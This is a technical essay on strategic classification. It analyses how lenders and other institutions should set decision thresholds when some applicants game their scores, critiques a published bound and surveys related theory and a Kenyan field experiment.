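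Lv and colleagues define the rational response as a response to the classifier itself. If people respond to the classifier in use, τ_A has only one possible value. As in the game of Hardt and colleagues, the only people who move are rejected people whose cost of reaching acceptance is low enough. Zuo and Khalili derive the same result in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) for any cost that rises with the increase in score, and Ebrahimi and colleagues derive it for three cost functions.

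If a rational model expects someone to move, the classifier therefore rejects them at *x* and accepts them at *b*(*x*). These two decisions always differ, so τ_A is 1, *w* equals ε_R, and the bound is exact. Because the classifier accepts all abstainers at their endpoints, ε_R is the share of abstainers who are unqualified. The condition τ_A > 2ε_R then means that more than half of the abstainers are qualified.

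The two-Gaussian population can serve as a check. With the threshold moved from 0 to 1, the expected manipulators are those who score between 0 and 1. If none of them manipulates, *P*(*A*) is 0.239 and ε_R is 0.285, so the increase is 0.239 × (1 − 0.570), or 10.3 points, the same as in the comparison of two classifiers. The figures agree because the expected manipulation would cancel the move, which makes the training error at a threshold of 1 equal to the clean error of 15.9% at a threshold of 0.

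ε_R has to be the error on the abstention set, and the overall training error is a poor substitute for it. Lv and colleagues expect ε_R to be small because training fits the classifier to the endpoints. But the people who can profit from manipulation start close to the line, where the classifier is least reliable. In the example, the training error is 15.9% overall and 28.5% among the abstainers. A designer who used the overall figure would predict an increase of 16.3 points.

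The condition can hold even if ε_R is large. If the threshold is the most accurate one for a population that responds, and the chance of being qualified rises with the score, then the lowest-scoring person who can still reach the threshold has a 50% chance of being qualified, and everyone who scores higher has a better chance. More than half of the abstainers are therefore qualified, as long as qualified and unqualified people with the same score are equally likely to abstain.

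τ_A falls below 1 when the designer calculates endpoints for one classifier but deploys another. Suppose the lender simulates manipulation against its old threshold of 600. The simulation raises everyone between 560 and 599 to exactly 600. Most of them would default, so the retrained classifier rejects scores of 600 and accepts only higher ones. It rejects these people at both their true scores and their endpoints, so τ_A is 0 and their abstention has no effect on the error.

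### Which people abstain

Abstention is probably related to qualification. Honest applicants may be more creditworthy than those who inflate their scores, or people who know they can't repay may be too discouraged to try. The table varies only which people between 0 and 1 abstain, with the threshold fixed at 1 and the training error at 15.9%. Everyone else behaves as the designer expected.

| Abstainers | *P*(*A*) | ε_R | Change in points | Error in use |
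|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the range | 0.239 | 0.285 | +10.3 | 26.1% |
| A random half | 0.119 | 0.285 | +5.1 | 21.0% |
| Only the qualified | 0.171 | 0 | +17.1 | 32.9% |
| Only the unqualified | 0.068 | 1 | −6.8 | 9.1% |

Accuracy suffers most when only the qualified behave honestly. The lender then rejects all the qualified people in the range and accepts all the unqualified ones, because only the unqualified inflate their scores. If only the unqualified abstain from inflating, the lender makes fewer errors than it planned for. The range contains about two and a half times as many qualified people as unqualified, so abstention raises the error unless the unqualified abstain at more than two and a half times the rate of the qualified. In a summary for general readers, Lv and colleagues write that over-defence and under-defence "reduce accuracy for everyone", which omits this condition.

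Ebrahimi and colleagues prove a similar result for people who misread the feature weights, when the firm expects rational manipulation and doesn't know about this bias. The firm does better than it would with a rational population if the people who fall short of the boundary because of their bias are mostly unqualified, and worse if they are mostly qualified. In this comparison, the paper weights each qualified person by the firm's gain from accepting them and each unqualified person by its loss from accepting them. The inequalities printed for the two cases appear to be swapped, so the directions given here follow the paper's explanation.

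In their simulations with two features, changing the qualified group's average was enough to turn the firm's gain from biased behaviour into a loss. In another simulated population, a firm that knew about the bias and chose the best classifier for it still did worse than it would have with rational people.

### A gap in the last step

The last step of the printed proof doesn't hold in general. Lv and colleagues multiply the result for *A* by *P*(*A*) and add "the contribution from" people outside *A*. The left side of their final inequality is the classifier's error with everyone at their true features, minus its training error. People whom the designer never expected to move contribute nothing to this difference, because their features start and end the same. But people who were expected to manipulate and did so are also outside *A*. The inequality evaluates them at features they no longer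 present, and their contribution can be positive or negative.

The paper does not discuss this case, but the table above contains a counterexample. Suppose only the qualified abstain. With everyone at their true features, the classifier's error is 26.1%, so the left-hand side is 26.1 minus 15.9, or 10.3 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The right-hand side, *P*(*A*)(1 − 2ε_R), is 17.1 points. The inequality fails because it requires the left-hand side to be at least as large as the right.

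The repair is to put the people outside *A* at their endpoints. Let *X̃* be *X* for those who abstain and *b*(*X*) for everyone else. Then

$$\Pr\big(g(\tilde X)\neq Y\big)-\Pr\big(g(b(X))\neq Y\big)\;\ge\;P(A)\,(\tau_A-2\varepsilon_R)$$

People outside *A* now have the same features in both terms, so their contributions cancel and the difference comes entirely from the abstainers, for whom the earlier steps are sound. In the counterexample, the left-hand side becomes 32.9 minus 15.9, which gives the required 17.1 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. This statement is also more useful, because a lender cares about the error on the applications it receives.

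The printed inequality is correct when everyone the designer expected to manipulate abstains, because nobody is then at an endpoint. Otherwise, the mistake mainly affects the size of the estimate. In the Gaussian example, the proposition's conclusion that the error at true features exceeds the training error still holds for any threshold above 0.5. A designer aiming for 1 would have to set the threshold half a standard deviation too low before the conclusion failed.

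### People who manipulate and fall short

Even the repaired inequality assumes that people either stay put or move exactly as far as expected. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' model, some people move towards the boundary but stop short of it. They are not in the abstention set, but the classifier rejects them just as it would have if they had abstained.

A small misjudgement can produce many such cases. Suppose applicants believe the lender's threshold is 638 when it is really 640. Those between 600 and 637 raise their scores to 638 and stop. Those with 638 or 639 believe they have already passed. The lender rejects all of them, as it would have if nobody had raised their score, even though the believed and true thresholds differ by only two points.

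In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) analyse this effect for firms that keep their classifier secret. Applicants must then estimate it, for instance from their friends' results. In Germany, a public project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. Ghalme and colleagues compare the firm's error when people respond to their estimate with its error when they respond to the true classifier, and call the difference the "price of opacity". Their enlargement set *E* contains everyone who is ultimately classified differently in the two cases. *E* can be much larger than the set on which the estimated and true classifiers disagree, because people who manipulate gather at the boundary.

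They split *E* into people the firm mislabels because its rule is secret and people it labels correctly for that reason. The price of opacity is the first group's share of the population minus the second's, so it can be negative. The firm already mislabels everyone in the second group when its rule is public. The price is therefore positive whenever *E*'s share of the population exceeds twice the error under the public rule. Lv and colleagues' bound has the same factor of 2, although the two results are five years apart and involve different reasons for people to misbehave from the designer's point of view.

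The argument covers any departure from expected behaviour. Let *F* be the set of people who get a different answer than the designer expected, whether they changed their inputs less than expected, more than expected or not at all. If the expected answer would have been wrong for a share *e* of them, the error in use differs from the training error by exactly *P*(*F*)(1 − 2*e*). An auditor who can compare expected with actual answers doesn't need to know why they differ.

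### The companion results

Proposition 4.5 of Lv and colleagues covers under-defence with the same proof. *B* is the set of people who were expected to move and went further than expected. τ_B is how often the classifier labels the point they reached differently from their expected endpoint. The bound is *P*(*B*)(τ_B − 2ε_R), where ε_R is now the residual training error on *B*. The bound needs the same repair, because it requires the people outside *B* to be at their expected endpoints.

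For a single threshold, however, this result is uninformative. Anyone expected to reach the threshold who goes beyond it is still accepted, so τ_B is 0. The lender's under-defence comes from people outside *B*, whom it expected to stay put because they were more than 40 points short of the threshold. The equivalent people in the Gaussian population add up to 1.75 when the designer expected 1, which raises the error from 15.9% to 22.1%. The formula for *F* includes these people. Proposition 4.5 applies to classifiers that can reject someone for going too far, such as one that treats an implausibly high income as a sign of fraud.

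Proposition 4.1 gives a lower bound on the error in use. If at least a share ε of the inputs in use lie within a distance γ of the threshold and have labels that contradict the classifier's answer, the error is at least ε, because the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. Lv and colleagues call the result an "irreducible deployment bias" caused by the difference between expected and actual behaviour, but the premise can hold without any such difference. In the Gaussian population with a threshold of 0 and no manipulation, 9.2% of applicants are within half a unit of the threshold and misclassified, even though no classifier based on this score can do better overall.

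### Training error is not the undefended classifier's error

Proposition 4.3 compares a classifier's error in use with its error in training. If the proposition's condition holds, the designer's forecast was too optimistic. The undefended classifier wouldn't necessarily have done better, since manipulation would have raised its error too.

Suppose a random fifth of the people who could gain by manipulating don't, and the rest respond rationally to whichever threshold is used. With the defended threshold of 1, the error is 17.9%, up from 15.9% in training. With the undefended threshold of 0, four fifths of the applicants between −1 and 0 inflate their scores and get in, and the error is 24.1%. The condition in the proposition holds, but returning to the old threshold would add more than six percentage points of error.

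A moved boundary can also do better than its training error suggests. Ehrenberg and colleagues' adversarially trained image network was more accurate on clean images than under the expected attack, but still less accurate on them than the undefended network.

Lv and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a classifier trained for the wrong pattern of manipulation. With the features that people actually present held fixed, its error is at most 2*d* higher than that of the best classifier for those features. Here *d* is the total variation distance between the expected and actual inputs, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. If nobody manipulates in the Gaussian example, *d* is 0.239, because that share of applicants was expected at different feature values. The bound allows the defended threshold to do up to 47.7 points worse than the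 best classifier, and it actually does 10.3 points worse. A smaller *d* guarantees a smaller maximum loss, but a bound this loose is little help in choosing between two particular thresholds.

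## Choosing how far to move when only some inputs are manipulated

A designer who expects some people to manipulate and others not to must choose one threshold for both. Suppose a share *p* of applicants present their true scores, and each of the others can add up to Δ and does so whenever it gets them accepted. At a threshold *t*, the lender accepts honest applicants with true scores of at least *t* and manipulators with true scores of at least *t* − Δ. If *E*(*t*) is the clean error at threshold *t*, the error in use is

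$$M(t)=p\,E(t)+(1-p)\,E(t-\Delta)$$

Raising the threshold increases over-defence in the first term and reduces under-defence in the second. "Honest" describes only what people do, so it includes people who have never heard of the rule.

The formula assumes that honest and manipulating applicants have the same mix of scores and labels. If they don't, each term needs its own error curve. When honest applicants are more creditworthy than manipulators with the same true score, refusing them does more harm, which favours a lower threshold. But refusing manipulators also brings more benefit, which favours a higher one, so the net effect depends on which of the two is larger.

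### The condition for the best threshold

Let *E*′(*t*) be the rate at which clean error rises as the threshold goes up. Raising the threshold slightly refuses the honest applicants who score just above *t*, which adds errors at the rate *pE*′(*t*). It also refuses manipulators whose true scores are just above *t* − Δ, most of whom are unqualified, and this removes errors at the rate −(1 − *p*)*E*′(*t* − Δ). At the best threshold the two rates are equal:

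$$p\,E'(t)=-(1-p)\,E'(t-\Delta)$$

If clean error is a smooth curve with its minimum at τ\*, then *E*′(τ\*) = 0, so the first small step above τ\* adds almost no error among honest applicants but already keeps out some unqualified manipulators. The last small step up to τ\* + Δ, the threshold that cancels the whole expected manipulation, barely reduces error among manipulators and adds the most error among honest applicants. The most accurate threshold is therefore strictly between τ\* and τ\* + Δ, as long as *p* is neither 0 nor 1.

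For short moves, clean error rises with the square of the distance from τ\*. Minimising *p*Δ₁² + (1 − *p*)(Δ − Δ₁)², where Δ₁ is the distance moved, gives

$$\Delta_1\approx(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The best increase in the threshold is roughly the average number of points that applicants add, counting honest applicants as adding zero. This holds even if manipulators differ in how many points they can add. If half of a lender's applicants add nothing, 30% add up to 20 points and 20% add up to 70, the average is 20, and the threshold should rise from 600 to about 620. A lender who planned for the most determined applicants would have raised it to 670.

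### The two-Gaussian population with a reach of 1

For the two-Gaussian population, the table compares the best threshold with a threshold of 0, which is best when no inputs are manipulated, and a threshold of 1, which exactly cancels a reach of 1.

| Honest share *p* | Best threshold | Error there | Error at 0 | Error at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 16.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 18.0% | 23.6% | 18.4% |
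| 0.5 | 0.50 | 18.8% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 18.0% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 16.8% | 16.9% | 25.1% |

When half the applicants are honest, the error rate is 21.0% with either no move or the full move, and 18.8% at the midpoint. When nine in ten are honest, the best threshold, about 0.08, lowers the error rate by less than a tenth of a point compared with not moving, whereas the full move raises it by more than eight points. A designer who expects little manipulation therefore loses almost no accuracy by leaving the boundary where it is.

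The midpoint is also a safe choice for a designer who doesn't know *p*. Clean error is the same at 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 gives 18.8% error whatever the honest share is. Any other threshold could do worse, depending on the share. The midpoint loses about two points of accuracy when nearly everyone is honest or nearly everyone manipulates.

A compromise threshold works badly when the reach is long. Suppose manipulators can add 4 instead of 1, and half the applicants are honest. A threshold of 2 then gives an error of 42.1%, because it refuses most qualified honest applicants and accepts most unqualified manipulators. Thresholds of 0 and 4 each give 32.9%. With an even split in this population, the midpoint is the best threshold only up to a reach of about 2.4. Beyond that, the midpoint still satisfies the first-order condition but is a local maximum of the error, so a designer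 should plot the whole curve of *M* before relying on the condition.

A partial move also loses its advantage if the chance of being qualified jumps at the old threshold, say from 0.2 to 0.8. If scores are spread evenly, raising the threshold then lowers accuracy on honest applicants and raises it on manipulators, both at constant rates. The best choice is therefore no move if more than half of applicants are honest and the full move if fewer are.

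### When over-defence outweighs the protection

A threshold is too high if lowering it slightly would reduce the error in use, which is the case when

$$p\,E'(t)>-(1-p)\,E'(t-\Delta)$$

For short moves, this means the designer has moved further than (1 − *p*)Δ. A threshold can be too high by this test and still do better than the undefended one. Under the quadratic approximation, a move is better than none until it is twice as long as the best move. If nine in ten inputs are honest, the example breaks even at a threshold of about 0.155.

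If the only options are no move and the full move, the full move does worse when

$$p\,[E(\tau^*+\Delta)-E(\tau^*)]>(1-p)\,[E(\tau^*-\Delta)-E(\tau^*)]$$

The brackets are equal in the two-Gaussian population, and nearly equal in any smooth population if the reach is short. Over-defence then outweighs the protection if more than half the applicants are honest.

Unequal error costs shift this balance. Let *q*(*x*) and *u*(*x*) be the shares of all applicants, per unit of score, who are qualified and unqualified at score *x*. With a cost of *c*ᵣ for each wrong rejection and *c*ₐ for each wrong acceptance, the threshold is too high when

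$$p\,[c_r\,q(t)-c_a\,u(t)]>(1-p)\,[c_a\,u(t-\Delta)-c_r\,q(t-\Delta)]$$

For the lender whose defaults cost four times as much as a lost customer, the cheapest threshold without manipulation is 0.69. Measured in lost customers, moving to 1.69 costs 0.105 per honest applicant, and staying at 0.69 costs 0.256 per manipulating applicant. The full move is therefore more expensive than no move only if more than 71% of applicants are honest. With an even split, the cheapest threshold is about 1.39, which is 70% of the way to 1.69 rather than halfway.

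If a wrong rejection is instead four times as bad as a wrong acceptance, the full move is the worse option once more than 29% of people are honest. A public body that decides who receives emergency support may well be in this position.

### Assuming that everyone is rational

A designer who assumes everyone is a well-informed, rational manipulator sets *p* to zero. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that this assumption leads to the highest optimal threshold within a broad class of response models. They consider a single score, where people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. The class contains every model in which nobody spends more on manipulation than acceptance is worth, and in which lowering the threshold never causes anyone to lose acceptance. This includes models in which people do nothing,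 respond only partly, or are any mixture of these types.

At a threshold of τ\* + Δ, nobody with a true score below τ\* can raise their score enough to be accepted, so everyone accepted is more likely qualified than not. Raising the threshold further can only exclude some of these people, so no model in the class justifies it. Most models justify a smaller increase, because some of the people who could reach the threshold don't.

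The highest threshold also places the greatest burden on qualified people. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore argue on moral grounds that an institution choosing among plausible models of behaviour should not select the one that does the most harm. An institution could answer that it should choose the most accurate model instead. Even then, it would need evidence to justify using the rational model, because that model errs in only one direction.

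### Why retraining does not find the best threshold

Many institutions skip the modelling and retrain their classifier on recent data, hoping it will settle at a good threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a rule stable if no other rule would do better on the data that results from using it. They call it optimal if no other rule would have a lower error when each rule is measured after people have responded to it. Retraining can stop only at a stable rule, which may not be optimal.

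When everyone in the two-Gaussian population manipulates, a threshold of 0.5 is stable. Applicants with true scores from −0.5 to 0.5 all present exactly 0.5, and half of them are qualified, so the lender gains nothing by excluding them. The lender's error is 18.8%, although a threshold of 1 would reduce it to 15.9%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold remains stable if any share of a random population never manipulates and the rest are rational. Retraining instead oscillates between the undefended threshold and a higher one. The higher threshold falls as the share that never manipulates grows.

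When half the applicants are honest, repeated retraining moves the threshold in a cycle. At a threshold of 0, manipulators with true scores from −1 to 0 all present a score of 0. Most are unqualified, so retraining puts the threshold just above them. A similar cluster forms at the new threshold, and retraining raises it again. With each rise, the lender refuses more qualified honest applicants. At about 0.41, it loses more by refusing them than it saves by excluding the cluster. No manipulator presents a score between 0 and 0.41, so this range looks safe in the data. Retraining therefore drops the threshold back to 0, and the climb starts again.

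The swing in the threshold hardly shrinks when honest people are rare. If they are 1% of applicants, it still moves between 0 and almost 0.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulation with 100,000 people.

This failure can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the lender with an even split uses the best threshold, 0.5. Its records contain no manipulators between −0.5 and 0.5, so an auditor using them would estimate that returning to 0 would cut the error from 18.8% to 17.3%, but the error would rise to 21.0% once applicants responded. A forecast for a new threshold has to include the response to that threshold, as *M*(*t*) does.

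According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining converges when the loss curves upwards strongly enough in the model's parameters and the data change only gradually as the model changes. A loss that counts mistakes violates the first condition. The second is hard to meet when rational applicants either jump to the threshold or stay put.

### Noisy responses and lower thresholds

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person perceives the threshold *t* as *t* + ξ and responds rationally to what they perceive. Here ξ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. People who perceive the threshold as too low stop short or do nothing, while those who perceive it as too high overshoot or give up because the effort seems too great. The error can come from secrecy about the rule, difficulty in understanding a published rule, or difficulty in controlling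 one's own score.

The model removes the cluster at the threshold and the empty range below it, neither of which Jagadeesan and colleagues found in American credit scores from 2003. Scores now change smoothly with the threshold, and a locally stable threshold exists even if some applicants are honest. "Locally stable" means that small adjustments to the threshold don't appear to help, though a large one still might.

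They also prove that, when cost equals the distance moved, the best threshold under noisy response burdens qualified people strictly less than the best threshold for rational agents. In their simulations, the threshold and the burden both fell as the noise or the share of honest people increased.

The formula for a mixed population helps explain the size of this effect. With any noise, half of the people perceive the threshold as too low. Those with true scores below *t* fall short of it, so the lender treats them as if they had been honest. The other half perceive the threshold as too high. They can still get in, but their reach is shorter because they aim higher than necessary. In the two-Gaussian population with a reach of 1, very slight noise therefore lowers the best threshold from 1 to about 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.3.

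As noise vanishes, the scores that people present gather ever more closely around the threshold, but half of them remain just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe this as approaching the rational model, which is true of the scores but not of the decisions. Real applicants who know they are unsure might aim a little higher for safety. The model leaves this out, so 0.5 is probably too low for a population that is careful and only slightly mistaken.

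### Rules with two cut-offs

So far the designer has chosen only the height of one threshold. Under the cost assumptions of Milli and colleagues, a more complex classifier would offer no advantage, because for every classifier some single threshold on the chance of being qualified gives the same accuracy and the same burden once everyone has responded rationally. Their result relies on people's labels staying fixed.

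In *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025), people's behaviour determines their true label. They can comply, which makes them qualified; cheat, which improves their score more easily but doesn't make them qualified; or do neither. For normally distributed scores and some similar families, the best rule has at most two cut-offs. In one example, the best single cut-off is 1.11. Rejecting only scores between −0.04 and 1.28 instead raises accuracy from 61% to 62% and reduces the share of people who cheat from 35% to 21%. This rule works because someone who doesn't cheat may now be accepted with a low score, and so has less to gain by cheating.

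A one-point gain hardly justifies a rule that accepts the lowest scorers and rejects those in the middle, and few lenders could defend such a rule to their customers. The example is more useful for showing that a designer can sometimes reduce the incentive to manipulate instead of raising the threshold for everyone.

### Who pays for a higher threshold

Error rates leave out the effort that a higher threshold demands of qualified people. As a formula, Milli and colleagues' social burden is

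$$B(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{lowest cost of reaching }t\;\big|\;\text{qualified}\big]$$

People already above the threshold count as having zero burden. In the two-Gaussian population, suppose the burden of raising a score by one unit equals the value of acceptance, which gives manipulators their reach of 1. The burden is then 8% of the value of acceptance at a threshold of 0, 20% at 0.5 and 40% at 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1 adds nearly twice as much burden as moving it from 0 to 0.5.

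Social burden measures the cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they incur it. Honest applicants do not incur it and may be refused instead. Compared with a threshold of 0, a threshold of 1 makes the lender refuse another 34% of qualified honest applicants, and a threshold of 0.5 makes it refuse another 15%. A report on a defended classifier should therefore give wrong rejections as well as social burden.

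Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold between the one that is best without manipulation and the one that is best when everyone responds strategically. Within this interval, raising the threshold increases both accuracy and burden, so the choice depends on how the designer values one against the other. Above the interval, raising it reduces accuracy and still adds burden. The interval is shorter when more applicants are honest. If nine in ten are honest, it runs only from 0 to 0.08 in the example, and a designer who chooses 0.5 adds burden without gaining accuracy.

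The burden can also differ between two groups, and Milli and colleagues call this difference the social gap. If the groups have the same scores but changing a score costs one of them κ times as much, the gap is κ − 1 times the other group's burden, and it grows with the threshold. With κ = 2, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases the gap from 8% to 40% of the value of acceptance.

Raising a threshold can burden one group more than another even when both face the same costs of raising their scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups under every linear cost they tried. The scores and repayments are real, but the costs are assumed, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect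 than for its size.

### Wrong decisions when groups have different reach

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) model an institution that must apply the same rule to two groups, one of which can manipulate its inputs more easily than the other. They show which errors the rule makes on each group. True scores determine who is qualified, so any errors come from manipulation.

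Suppose everyone with a true score of at least 600 is qualified, and that low-cost applicants can add 40 points to their score but high-cost applicants only 10. A threshold of 640 would be perfect for the low-cost group, and 610 would be perfect for the high-cost group. At 620, the lender wrongly accepts low-cost applicants from 580 to 599 and wrongly rejects high-cost applicants from 600 to 609. Hu and colleagues prove that every sensible threshold has this pattern, however the lender weighs the two kinds of error. Thresholds below 610 or above 640 add errors of one kind without removing any of the other.

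Honest applicants are the extreme case of a high-cost group, with a reach of zero. The designer's compromise therefore rewards manipulation, because the applicants it wrongly accepts are manipulators and those it wrongly rejects are honest. When scores predict qualification imperfectly, both groups experience both kinds of error, but the compromise still shifts decisions in favour of manipulators and against honest applicants.

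Subsidising manipulation by the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the institution. In an example by Hu and colleagues, the institution pays 44% of the high-cost group's expenses and then raises its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. It classified this group perfectly before the subsidy, but now it rejects qualified members with true scores from 0.300 to 0.348, and those it accepts pay more despite the subsidy. In the low-cost group, the unqualified members who were accepted before are now rejected, and those still accepted pay more. Hu and colleagues don't show that this outcome is typical, and they note that an institution can avoid it by keeping its classifications the same when it introduces the subsidy.

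### The institution's case for a strict threshold

A lenient threshold also does harm. At a threshold of 0, the lender accepts an additional 34% of unqualified manipulators, the same as the share of qualified honest applicants it would additionally refuse at 1. If only a quarter of applicants are honest, moving the threshold all the way from 0 to 1 lowers the error from 23.6% to 18.4%. An institution with good evidence of widespread manipulation has a strong case for moving most of the way.

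Wrong acceptances can also hurt people outside the institution. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. A strict rule could exclude people in need, who may find it very hard to change their features, but every successful manipulator takes resources that someone in need could have used. The organisation should therefore choose an intermediate threshold. A loan to someone who will default may harm the borrower as well as the lender.

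If people's effort to reach a higher score makes them better able to repay, the threshold has changed their label as well as their features, and Milli and colleagues accept that the burden may then be justified. That argument doesn't apply when the extra points come from cosmetic changes.

Finally, a threshold that is too strict at first may be right later. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance novelists who exchanged advice in private chat groups on how to exploit Amazon's book recommendations. When such knowledge spreads slowly, they suggest starting at the undefended threshold and raising it gradually. In the two-Gaussian population, the best threshold rises from 0.08 to 0.50 to 0.92 as the honest share falls from 90% to 50% to 10%. A lender who instead starts at 1 refuses many qualified people while hardly anyone knows how to manipulate.

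## Estimating how much manipulation to expect

The best threshold for a mixed population depends on what share of people will manipulate and how many points they can add, and a designer rarely knows either in advance. Models of strategic classification usually derive the number of points from the cost of changing features. A designer who underestimates this cost will overestimate how many points people can add, and will over-defend.

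### What a wrong estimate costs

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) consider a designer who can't revise a classifier after seeing how people respond to it. They prove that any error in the assumed cost of manipulation, however small, can ruin the accuracy of a classifier that would have been perfect if the assumption had been right.

The lender example can reproduce their construction. Suppose every qualified applicant has a true score of 601, every unqualified applicant has 599, and the lender estimates that all of them can add up to 40 points. If the estimate is right, a threshold of 640 separates the groups perfectly, because only the qualified can reach it. But if applicants can add only 37 points, the qualified reach at most 638 and the lender refuses everyone. If they can add 43, the unqualified can reach 642 and the lender accepts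 everyone. Any threshold that is perfect for a reach of 40 lies between 639 and 641, so it fails in the same two ways. The proof covers smaller errors about reach by putting the two groups closer together.

With several features, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld pick a combination of features along which the two costs allow different reach. They place the qualified and the unqualified on two parallel planes, separated by less than the difference in reach. If a share ε of the population is qualified, a classifier built for too much reach has an error of ε, and one built for too little has an error of 1 − ε. (The last clause of the printed theorem names the second cost twice, but the proof requires the first cost in one of those places.)

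No real population is packed so tightly around the boundary, and here the distribution was chosen to fit the mistake. A second theorem covers a milder case, in which everyone manipulates and the two groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, each centred at a distance *m* from the best boundary. If the designer misjudges reach by *h*, the error rises by

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)-\frac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-h}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+h}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

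where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With *m* and σ both equal to 1, this is the two-Gaussian population, and the formula reproduces the losses found earlier for a moved threshold, because misjudging reach by *h* puts the threshold a distance *h* from where it should be. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size do equal damage.

When the groups are far apart, the loss stays small for longer and then rises steeply. If *m* is 1 and σ is 0.2, the undefended classifier makes almost no mistakes on clean inputs. An *h* of 0.5 adds only 0.3 points of error, but an *h* of 1 adds 25 points and an *h* of 1.5 adds nearly 50.

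Errors in reach can become that large when some features cost little to change. If acceptance is worth 1 and a feature costs 0.02 per point, people can add 50 points. If the true cost is 0.01, they can add 100. The same 0.01 error for a feature that costs 1 per point changes reach by only about 0.01 points. A designer with a limited research budget should therefore spend it on the features that cost least to change.

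Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that a designer who deliberately assumes low manipulation costs, believing that too much protection is safer than too little, ignores the qualified people whom the classifier rejects at their true features. These people correct the classifier's mistake when they manipulate their features, but they can't do so if the boundary is set for larger changes than they can make.

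### Training for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the designer specify a set of plausible costs and train the classifier whose error is lowest under the worst cost in the set. This is simple with a single score. If everyone in the two-Gaussian population has the same reach, somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the method sets the threshold at 1, and the error can't exceed 18.8%. This bound also holds if reach varies from person to person within that range, because the population's error is then an average of the errors for each reach.

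If the designer knows only that reach is between 0 and 4, the same method gives a threshold of 2 and guarantees an error of at most 42.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore advise making the set no larger than necessary.

For a linear classifier with many features, they replace the count of mistakes with a loss that is easier to minimise. An example with features *x* and label *y* (+1 or −1) contributes

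$$\max\{0,\;1-y(\beta^\top x+\rho)\}$$

where β holds the feature weights, with a constant term left implicit, and ρ is the most that a person can add to their score under the assumed cost. Since the cost affects the loss only through ρ, finding the worst cost means searching over a single number. The algorithm sorts the training examples and checks each value of ρ at which one of them starts or stops contributing to the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under the worst cost, and repeats. A penalty proportional to ρ discourages weight on features that are cheap to change. If the penalty is large enough, it also makes the problem convex, so training can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

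The work is theoretical, and its guarantee assumes that people respond rationally and that the true cost is in the set, so data on how people behave are still needed.

### Paying people to change their behaviour

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight obtained such data from a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). Participants, who were adults with smartphones able to travel to a research centre in Nairobi, installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them weekly. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants and explains that the app imitates digital lenders, which calculate credit scores from phone use.

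In the first stage, the researchers measured what it costs people to change each behaviour. Every week they randomly assigned each participant to a control group, which received a flat payment, or to a challenge such as earning 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent after 6 pm. They also randomised the rate. The highest rate was eight times the lowest positive one, and some participants lost money for each action. The researchers assumed that the cost of a change grows with the square of its size. Under that assumption, the best response is to change the behaviour by an amount equal to the payment per action divided by a cost coefficient, with an adjustment for the person's skill. The researchers could therefore estimate the coefficient from how much behaviour changed with the rate.

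The coefficient was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so the same payment per action adds nearly 14 times as many texts as calls. The coefficient for calls received was 1.11, presumably because receiving a call takes another person's cooperation. The 2020 version adds that complex behaviours, such as the variability of call lengths, were harder to manipulate than simple ones, such as their average.

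The researchers also tried to infer the costs of changing behaviour from hypothetical survey questions, which are cheaper than paying people to change what they do. For the seven behaviours used in their final prediction rules, the experimental cost coefficients differed by a factor of about 100, while the survey coefficients differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Respondents evidently could not predict well which behaviours they would find easy to change.

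In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had, say, a high income. Some saw the rule in plain language, with sliders showing how each behaviour would affect the payment. Others knew only what the app was predicting. To set the payment, the app used either a naive rule, trained as if behaviour were fixed, or a robust rule, which allowed for the measured costs of changing behaviour. People who couldn't see the rule couldn't tell which one they faced, so the researchers could pool their data and compare both rules on the same behaviour.

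According to the 2020 version, showing people the rule worsened predictions by 23% on average for naive rules and about 8% for robust ones. The 2026 appendix gives separate errors for each rule, but these are forecasts from the estimated model of behaviour. The table shows the forecast root-mean-square errors for income, in dollars.

| Rule for income | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.572 | 3.876 |
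| Robust, costs from survey | 3.577 | 3.644 |
| Robust, costs from experiment | 3.584 | 3.591 |

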